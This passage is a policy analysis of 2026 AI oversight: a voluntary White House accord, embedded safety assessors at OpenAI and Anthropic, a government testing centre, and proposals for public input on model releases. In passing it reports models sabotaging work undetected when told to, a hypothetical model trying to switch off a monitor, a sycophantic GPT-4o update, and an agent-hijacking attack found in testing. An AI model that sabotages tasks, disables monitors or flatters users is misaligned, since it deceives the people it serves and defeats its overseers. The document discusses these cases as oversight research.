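Opponents worry about what officials would do with the power to block models. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports House Speaker Mike Johnson's argument that if Congress rushes to regulate, the United States will "lose the race to China". Mistakenly blocking a model also does harm, for example by keeping it from people who would have used it to repair hospital software. Voters are more likely to blame an official for a disaster than for a benefit they never saw, so officials may block too much. They could also use the power against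 a company they dislike.

The Fable 5 shutdown gives that last fear some support, but it also weakens the case against a statute. The government brought about the shutdown without any law written for the purpose, so refusing to pass one doesn't guarantee that officials will leave releases alone. A statute could at least set a test for such orders, require reasons and impose a time limit. Cruz's independent judges could help if an official could suspend a model for a few days but then had to persuade a judge to extend the order.

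A test of "imminent catastrophic risk" would make it hard to block a model out of political dislike, but it might also exclude a serious danger that is still months away. The FRONTIER Act would cover internal use, so in principle the secretary could have stopped the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. But somebody at OpenAI would have had to report the warnings first, and if the bill defines a catastrophe as the states do, the attack probably would not have qualified as one.

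## The White House Accord and outside assessors inside the companies

On 29 September 2026, the day Ted Cruz blocked Mark Warner's AI safety bill in the Senate, President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed a one-page voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The companies' promises included letting outsiders check their safety controls. Earlier that month, OpenAI and Anthropic had gone further by offering to let outside assessors work inside their companies, and by mid-November both had agreed terms with some assessors.

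### Four promises and no enforcer

The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each signatory promised to have:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep them from breaking into other computer systems
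- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets problems fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of its board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The first promise covers training, so it applies to dangers that arise before a release, like the attack on Hugging Face. But the accord has no enforcement body and no penalty for breaking a promise. Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model. The companies will work out standards among themselves at regular meetings. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), it "may make sense to codify these steps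 into laws or regulations" later.

A signatory that boasted about the accord while ignoring it might still be sued for misleading the public, as California is suing OpenAI. But the accord's wording is so general that a breach would be hard to prove.

On 3 December, members of Trump's AI task force met the companies and set some dates, which CNA (2026) reported:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
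|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls, and "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check, because from January anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. However, the auditor need not have examined anything by then. None of the four promises requires a company to publish the auditor's reports or to delay a model until the auditor is satisfied. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can already halt a release, but the accord does not give other companies' committees that power.

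### The September pledge and the November agreements

Outside assessors have usually had much less to work with than a company's own staff. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that they often get little time, little information and limited access to the model, which makes their conclusions less reliable. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. An embedded assessor works inside the company, uses some of the same tools and records as its staff, and can study a model while it is still in training. After Dario Amodei proposed this arrangement in his September essay, Sam Altman promised that assessors at OpenAI would have "employee-like access".

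On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the safety or inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz sets out the main terms in a blog post. The assessors can publish findings after OpenAI removes confidential information, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), but the details vary:

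| Assessor | Subject | Access and time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; six people for four months | Two reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions of the model saved during that run, samples of its work and monitoring records | Findings, with redactions |
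| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Selected models, tests and results; six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Within its chosen training run, METR can set its own priorities and search for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this arrangement was "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misbehaviour. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on the two sides agreeing on its scope.

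Transluce and OpenAI also plan a longer assessment, of about eight weeks, in early 2027. It would cover how test results inform decisions to release a model, which none of the first assessments addresses directly.

### How Apollo's terms work

Apollo's agreement gives the clearest picture of what an embedded assessor can do. Apollo will examine four claims about OpenAI's models:

1. Training did not encourage them to subvert their developers' control.
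2. Demanding tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
3. They have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

The fourth claim is already open to some doubt, because OpenAI disclosed in September that GPT-6 Astra, when testers told it to sabotage its work, could sometimes do so without being detected.

Suppose an engineer wants to tell Apollo about a model that tried to switch off a monitor. If OpenAI has not approved the engineer for such conversations, Apollo must involve the company before discussing anything of substance. Apollo can then publish the account only if it establishes the facts independently or OpenAI formally confirms them. To establish the facts, it would probably need internal records, which OpenAI can withhold because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, according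 to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

If OpenAI refuses to confirm the story, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when a conclusion depends on it, but it cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Readers might therefore know that information is missing but not what it is.

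Asking for confirmation is a normal and sensible way for an assessor to avoid publishing office gossip as fact. The rule about unapproved employees is harder to defend, because people are less likely to report a problem if their employer will know they are talking.

The terms are still better than those of a trial that METR and Redwood Research ran at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Their two researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. They gave the company a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo can at least tell readers how redactions affect its conclusions.

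### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired think it did not. All three had been closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators, argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors get the same access as employees and are not simply hired for a specific job. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni recalled that in his last week at the company, auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access. When he asked colleagues why, since Altman had already promised much more, nobody had a good answer.

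The fired employees may judge their former employer harshly, but others made similar complaints. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Transluce's terms do mention researchers who can provide context, so it is not entirely clear how much contact each group will have. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI's stated reason for firing the three was improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. He argues that the firings, justified or not, could make remaining staff more cautious about what they tell assessors.

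OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said the assessors were getting deep access to the most sensitive tools and models that matter for judging important safety claims. OpenAI linked the programme to the accord, "where we agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls", in a statement quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

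OpenAI is probably meeting the accord's undemanding requirement for an outside evaluator, but it is not giving "employee-like access" in any ordinary sense, because the evaluators need permission to talk to most of its staff and new employees usually don't. Its best defence is that a team with a precise question and the right data may learn more in four months than a team with free access but no clear question.

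That is true of problems the company already knows it should look for. But before the attack on Hugging Face, people at OpenAI had each seen only part of the danger, and an outsider reading staff messages might have connected what they had seen. An assessor who sees only the records agreed in advance depends on the company to know which records matter.

### What Anthropic and others have done

Anthropic came closer to keeping its promise. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but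 it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute those redactions without revealing the withheld information.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who study the same risks. This differs greatly in practice from OpenAI's approved lists.

METR's terms are the highest of three levels that Anthropic is developing. Assessors at the middle level will receive less information but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish, so not every "independent" assessor of Claude has METR's freedoms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic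 may expand SecureBio's rights after the review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture.

*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight*, a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express, cites two people who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what assessors could publish, although both had endorsed editorial independence the month before. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. A few days later, Anthropic's position had apparently softened.

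Google DeepMind has tried a different arrangement with AVERI, an auditing organisation led by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three Google researchers as writing that in this pilot "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Hiding the prompts makes it harder for a company to train a model to pass a particular test, and lets a government use secret material, such as questions about weapons, without showing it to the developer. It does not by itself give the evaluator information about what happens inside the company.

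Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot that METR ran in February and March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement is easy to add to any assessment and helps readers judge how much to trust the published version.

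### What the assessors have to lose

An assessor that depends on a company for income has a reason to be lenient. METR tries to avoid this by refusing payment for its risk assessments, though it accepts free access to models and the tokens to run them (METR's *Featured Research*). Its funding comes from other sources, with about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026 (METR's *Updates*). Anthropic's criteria also rule out assessors that own its shares or receive its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

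Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. Mowshowitz thinks its agreement looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned this down, which counts in its favour, but an assessor has a reason to stay on good terms with a company that might one day buy it.

Even an assessor that takes no money needs access, and the companies can limit or end it. METR and Redwood Research were unusually open about how this affected their report on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, which grew to six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but said that worry about discouraging companies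 from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

That worry was reasonable, since a harsh report that led every company to refuse access to outside assessors might leave the public knowing less. But because of the same worry, a company can soften a report without asking for any changes. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that assessors know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

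The companies also fear that an assessor who moves between rivals could carry valuable secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers got no sensitive information. One measure under discussion would stop people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but assessors would find it harder to compare companies, and a small assessment organisation might come to depend on a single host company.

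A right to publish is therefore most useful when the assessor can use it without fear of the consequences. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter asking for independent control over findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Protection from retaliation matters because a company that cannot veto a report may still decline to invite the assessors back.

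### The government's own testers

A public body should be freer from these pressures, because it doesn't need the companies' goodwill to survive. The US has such a body. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now called CAISSI, a name that includes "Super Intelligence". In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

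These agreements are voluntary, but they have produced useful work. In 2025 the centre's researchers found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. They first thought attackers could not exploit the flaws, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent. The resulting attack succeeded about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

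The centre has since lost much of its control over what it makes public. In April 2026 the White House asked the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. His successor left after a few months. In May the centre announced that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI, and the White House told it to take the announcement down. In June officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out Trump's executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre continued to test models for other agencies.

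In October The Information reported that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The following month the Associated Press cited two former officials who said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, carried by La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, adds that the White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

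Some people think moving closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The money would help, since the centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's and a seventh of what METR raised in six months. Testers near the White House might also be better placed to correct officials who misunderstand a jailbreak.

But the officials they would report to also want the United States to stay ahead in AI, and their administration has been in open conflict with Anthropic. Critics mostly fear that the White House will tone down findings to please the industry, but it could equally encourage harsh findings about a company it dislikes. Publishing the results would help outsiders detect either kind of bias, so the halt in publication does more damage than the new reporting line would alone.

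### What independence would require

An assessor is independent of a company when the company cannot choose it, withhold money or information from it, or punish it for its conclusions. METR's arrangement at Anthropic meets part of this standard, because METR controls its findings and takes no fee. But Anthropic invited METR and decided what to exclude. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks, but a bank does not invite its inspectors and cannot send them away.

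The remedy for private assessors would be to have someone other than the developer assign them, and to set a minimum level of access by law. A fee on all developers could pay for the work, so that no assessor depends on one customer. A neutral person with access to the withheld material could settle disputes over redactions. At present the company decides what counts as secret, and METR can only complain in public. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but developers will still hire their own auditors.

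A government centre needs protection from politicians as well as companies. A director with a fixed term would be harder to remove. Congress could also give the centre a secure budget and a duty to publish, with exceptions for details that would help attackers. The Associated Press compares the centre with the federal agency that crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets safety standards. That agency does not need car makers' permission to examine their cars.

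Independence would make these assessors' findings more credible, but it would not give any of them the power to stop a release. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch and published a summary on launch day. It had its results in time to warn OpenAI but could not make the company wait. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the day after announcing its four embedded assessments, when Apollo's four months of work were still to come.

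CAISSI cannot block a model either. A different part of the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took Claude Fable 5 offline, and CAISSI can only give it evidence.

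## Proposals to give the public a say in release decisions

Ordinary people have even less influence over a release than outside assessors do, because neither the companies nor the US government gives them a formal role in the decision. Proposals to change this range from online surveys to a ban on the most powerful systems until the public accepts them.

Some proposals would give the public a say in how a model behaves, for example whether a chatbot should take sides on abortion. Others would give the public a say in the conditions for releasing it, such as passing an outside test. The most ambitious would extend this to whether anyone should build or release such a model at all. Companies have experimented almost entirely with questions about behaviour. These are also the least disruptive for them, because a company can make a chatbot's answers on abortion more balanced and still launch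 it on schedule.

### Asking people how a chatbot should behave

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 US adults to write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic already trained its own chatbot, Claude, with a "constitution", a written list of principles for choosing between possible answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants submitted 1,127 proposed rules and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers removed duplicates and unusable entries, which left 275.

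To pass, a rule needed support from people with differing opinions, not just a simple majority. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to their opinions, estimated how likely a member of each group was to agree with a rule, and multiplied the two probabilities. A rule with 90 percent support in one group and 85 percent in the other would score 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77, and pass the cut-off of roughly 0.72. A rule with 95 percent support in one group and 40 percent in the other would score 0.38 and fail, even if the first group was much larger. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring reduces that problem, but it does little for a minority too small to form its own group.

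Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the ideas in the public's version also appeared in the company's, but the public's put more weight on objectivity and on being accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias than the other in all nine social categories tested, and did about as well at language and mathematics. But the researchers had a lot of influence over the result, since they screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, wrote 21 statements to start the discussion and chose the cut-off.

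Anthropic used some of this work in its products, though nothing obliged it to. In its model card for Claude 3, published in March 2024, the company reports that it took a principle about respecting disability rights from the research. In January 2026 it published a new constitution. Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who helps design citizens' assemblies, writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team wrote the document with input from Claude and a handful of outside experts. She urges the company to open the next revision to the public, and points out that it had already used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in a single week how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for.

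OpenAI's first attempt was its 2023 Democratic Inputs to AI programme, which funded ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to test ways of gathering public opinion. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023), a report from a project with the Taiwanese consultation network vTaiwan, raised the broader issue of who should make decisions about AI and under what oversight. The programme's grants paid for prototypes, which OpenAI had no duty to adopt. Landemore, who advised the programme, complains that it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

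OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the company's next experiment, which had a more direct effect on its rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

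The 80 percent figure may overstate how well OpenAI's rules matched participants' views, because the company had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences. When the rules were vague, the model may have relied on what people usually like. OpenAI's internal reviewers then responded to the disagreements by adopting some changes, postponing others and rejecting some on principle or because they were impractical. They had a reason to keep this control, since participants judged one conversation at a time and could not see whether a more permissive rule would help someone manipulate voters on a large scale. Still, OpenAI did not check with the participants that its final proposals matched what they meant.

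Meta tried a more demanding method, in which people discuss a subject in small groups before giving their opinions. In 2022, it and Stanford University brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Meta ran two smaller forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 participants, who discussed subjects such as data retention and how open chatbots should be with users. These forums are good evidence that ordinary people can discuss AI policy in large numbers, but Meta did not ask participants about delaying a product, so there is no evidence here that a company would do so because of what people said.

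### Approval before release

Under a licensing system, a public authority would decide whether a company could release a model. This idea was once fairly mainstream in the industry. In May 2023 Sam Altman and Gary Marcus, who disagree about most AI questions, both asked Congress for an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. Landemore, Sorota and Tang recall in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* that Marcus also wanted scientists to test new models before their public release.

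Two reports that year developed the idea. Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that governments needed safety standards, a way to see what developers were doing, and a way to enforce the standards, possibly through licences. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, studied the FDA in *Safe before sale* and proposed approval gates at several stages of a model's life. Developers would have to prove safety at each gate and pay fees to fund the regulator.

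Licensing would shift the burden of proof from the government to the developer. The US government forced Claude Fable 5 offline after its release and gave few reasons. Under licensing, the developer would have to justify the release beforehand, and if the evidence were unclear, the model would stay off the market until someone produced better evidence.

### From application to decision

The table compares the FDA's procedure for a new drug with a possible version for frontier models. The timings in the right-hand column are invented, except for the 45-day main review, which matches the early-access period in Senator Mark Warner's bill.

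| Stage | New medicine in the United States | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Before risky tests | The company submits a plan for trials in people and may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects | The developer submits a plan for dangerous internal tests, and the regulator has 14 days to object |
| Gathering evidence | Trials in patients, usually over several years | Tests of capabilities, behaviour and safeguards, over 4 to 8 weeks |
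| Checking the application | The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether it is complete enough to review | 7 days |
| Main review | The FDA's goal is 10 months for a standard application and 6 for a priority one | 45 days, including 21 for public comment |
| Outside advice | A committee of experts may discuss the drug in public, but the FDA need not follow its advice | A panel that includes members of the public questions the developer and gives advice |
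| Decision | The FDA approves the drug or explains what is wrong with the application | The regulator approves the model, sets conditions or refuses, and publishes its reasons |
| After approval | The company reports side effects, and the FDA can withdraw approval | The company releases the model in stages, reports incidents and applies again for major updates |

The model would wait 52 days from application to decision. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart, so a review of this length would take up most of the time between flagships. OpenAI's revenue shortfall in the autumn of 2026 was about $1 billion. If a month's delay costs that much, the review would cost about $1.7 billion. The true cost would probably be lower, because the company could finish its own testing and prepare the launch while it waited.

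One problem with comparing AI models to medicines is that a drug stays the same after approval, while a model can keep changing. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. A regulator would have to decide which updates needed a new review. Reviewing every update would slow the company's repair of faults, but reviewing only the largest could allow the release of an update like the one in April 2025, which made GPT-4o flatter users, without anyone outside the company examining it.

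A drug trial also has a fairly clear aim, such as finding out whether patients with a particular cancer live longer. A frontier model has many uses, and regulators have no agreed measure of how much harm to expect from it. People who jailbreak a model also look for situations its testers missed, whereas patients in a trial don't try to make the drug fail. An approval would therefore be less reliable for a model than for a drug, and monitoring after release would matter more.

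A drug company needs clearance before it tests a drug on people, as well as before it sells it. In this respect, medicines offer a better example than the usual phrase "pre-market approval" suggests. A similar rule for dangerous internal tests could have covered the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, whereas a rule about sales would not have applied to it.

### Comment periods and public seats

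Licensing would give officials more power but would not by itself give the public a direct say. An agency could add one by publishing the developer's safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for a particular use, and inviting comments before the decision. The agency could leave out details that would help attackers, and it would have to answer the main objections. Security researchers, hospitals and companies that depend on vulnerable software might well notice dangers that the developer missed.

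Anyone can flood a public comment process. In 2021 New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments in a federal debate over internet rules were fake. AI has since made it much easier to write a million comments that all look different. An agency would do better to judge comments by their evidence than to count them, but then the process would favour people with the time and knowledge to write good ones.

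Members of the public could also sit on the body that makes the decision. Under US rules on medical research, a study with human subjects already needs approval from a board that includes a member with no other connection to the institution and a member whose main concerns are not scientific. OpenAI could add such members to its Safety and Security Committee, which can already halt a release. A lone public member would be easy to outvote, though, and a duty of confidentiality might prevent that person from explaining an objection publicly. The seat would be more useful if the company had to publish any dissent, with secrets removed.

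### The Statement on Superintelligence

Under licensing, a company may release a model if it meets the conditions. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, goes further and calls for a ban on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that such AI can be built safely and kept under control, and until its development has "strong public buy-in". The institute's accompanying press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, complains that companies are pursuing dangerous technology without broad public consent.

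The statement has attracted 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* lists five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from the left and right among the signatories. The signatures are evidence that opposition to superintelligence extends beyond one political camp, but the signatories chose to sign, so their views can't be taken as those of the public as a whole.

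The statement's buy-in requirement would keep work on superintelligence banned until the public agreed to it, whereas at present a company can go ahead unless someone stops it. But the text does not explain how to measure buy-in, how much would be enough or which country's public would have to agree. A referendum, a vote in a legislature and an opinion poll could all give different answers. The demand also covers only superintelligence, so it would not have stopped the release of a less capable model such as Claude Mythos Preview. Developers and the public would first have to agree on which systems count as superintelligence.

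### What the polls asked

Polls can at least indicate whether Americans already accept what the companies are doing, and several pollsters asked them in September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll, and *Trump and AI* (2026) gives the results of an online poll of likely voters. In the table, only text in quotation marks is exact wording.

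| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slow or about right? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, ending 20 September | 1,277 adults | Would it be good or bad to slow AI development? | Good 55%, bad 13%, the rest unsure or no answer |
| Reuters/Ipsos, same poll | Same | Is it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the rest of the world? | Safely 73%, stay ahead 23% |
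| *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September | 1,007 likely voters | "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" | Safety 76%, innovation 12%, not sure 11% |

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. According to El Balad's Arabic report on the poll, *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 30 percent wanted to pause the development of powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47 percent wanted to slow it down. Another 14 percent favoured the current pace, and 5 percent favoured a faster one.

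These results are too consistent to dismiss, but the wording of the questions affects the answers. Quinnipiac's question included a reason to slow down, which may help explain why 77 percent chose to slow or pause, compared with the 55 percent who told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing down would be good. Choosing "safety" over "innovation" is also easy when the question mentions no downside. A harder question would be whether people would wait six more months for a model that could help find new medicines. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 69 percent thought it important to keep competing with China.

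Polls on a ban are harder to interpret. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports that the organisers' own polling found 64 percent agreement with the statement and 5 percent support for the status quo. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarises a later poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development without stopping it. People could hold both views, since the statement would ban one kind of AI and CBS asked about AI in general. The organisers also have an interest in the result, so an independent poll on the same text would be more convincing.

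None of these polls asked people whether a company should release a particular model. Frazier (2026) argues in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polling indicates only broadly how people would judge different proposals, and does not show what sort of regulation they want or who they think should enforce it.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is meant to show what people would think if they had time to learn about a subject. The organisers select members by lottery so that they resemble the population. The members then hear from experts, discuss the evidence and make recommendations.

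In November 2025, 40 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland met as a citizens' assembly on AI, which was accompanied by a survey of 734 people. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) contains their 20 proposals. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* gives the main themes as privacy, transparency and meaningful human control, and offers the report as a "compass" for policymakers. No company or government had to act on the proposals. In Edinburgh, 99 people attended a one-day event in spring 2026. University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls it a "stakeholder assembly", and the resulting report recommends holding a citizens' assembly on AI.

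Experience with other assemblies suggests that their influence depends on what officials promise beforehand. In Ireland, an assembly's recommendation on abortion led to a 2018 referendum that changed the constitution. In France, President Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", but the government and parliament weakened or dropped many of them.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose an assembly that would represent the whole world and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Patel and Wilson (2025) had already argued in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that such a body could counter the race between nations.

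Landemore and Tang describe the race as a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best if all cooperate, but each player will cooperate only if they trust the others to. In the earlier example with two developers, each earned 6 if both waited, but either could earn 9 by releasing alone. If releasing alone earned only 5, because the lead might end in disaster, each would prefer to wait as long as it trusted its rival to wait too. Landemore and Tang believe the real race is closer to this second case. They want outside evaluators to check that developers are waiting, and the assembly to act as a witness all sides can believe.

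This is plausible for companies whose leaders fear a catastrophe but less so for those that think the danger is small, because a company that expects no disaster will still see the 9. An assembly might persuade some of these companies to wait, but it could not force them to. Landemore's earlier plan aims for less legal force. It would begin with an online consultation through the big chatbots, followed by live discussions and then national and global assemblies. The resulting "constitution" for AI would have the moral weight of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights but no court to enforce it. She acknowledges that the chatbots might distort people's opinions when summarising them.

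### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that ordinary people can judge whether a test of a model's hacking skills is sound. Most can't, and neither can most members of Congress. But an expert who estimates that a model has a 2 percent chance of helping cause a serious attack has not shown whether the model's benefits are worth that risk. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* argues that experts, companies and politicians can't settle such inherently political questions alone. Experts could therefore estimate the risk and a public body could set the limit, though the two tasks are not fully separate in practice because experts also have to choose which risks to measure.

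Speed is a more serious difficulty. An assembly that meets over several months would finish after a company had released its next model. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens Assembly Should and Should Not Decide*, suggests that assemblies set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and review afterwards whether those officials acted legitimately. This would have been useful for Fable 5, when officials had no agreed limits to follow. DemocracyNext replies that slowing things down a little is part of the purpose. That might reassure people who think AI is developing too fast, but it would not reassure a company losing $1 billion a month.

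Some evidence has to stay secret. If a safety case described exactly how a model could attack a power grid, publishing it would enable the harm the review was supposed to prevent. A few members of the public could see such material under a duty of confidentiality, as jurors sometimes do in trade-secret trials. The rest of the public would have to trust them, which is still better than trusting only the company, provided someone independent decides what is secret.

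Licensing could also protect the companies it is meant to restrain. OpenAI can pay for lawyers and withstand a two-month wait more easily than a new competitor can, so Altman's 2023 request for licensing deserves some suspicion. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by exempting companies below a certain revenue, as California does with its most extensive requirements. Regulatory capture is harder to prevent. Fees from drug companies pay for about two thirds of the FDA's work on human medicines, and critics have long worried that this makes the agency too friendly to the industry. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a blog essay, argues that choosing a panel's members at random protects it against capture. Random selection does make members hard to lobby in advance, but companies could still try to influence the experts who brief them.

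President Trump's main objection to slowing AI development is that China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). A US licensing requirement could apply to Chinese companies that sell models to Americans, but it would not stop people from downloading models with public weights or slow down China's military. However, China has required public chatbots to pass a security assessment since 2023, largely to control political content, and this has not stopped it from competing. The objection is strongest against a long delay that applies only to American companies, and much weaker against a review of a few weeks.

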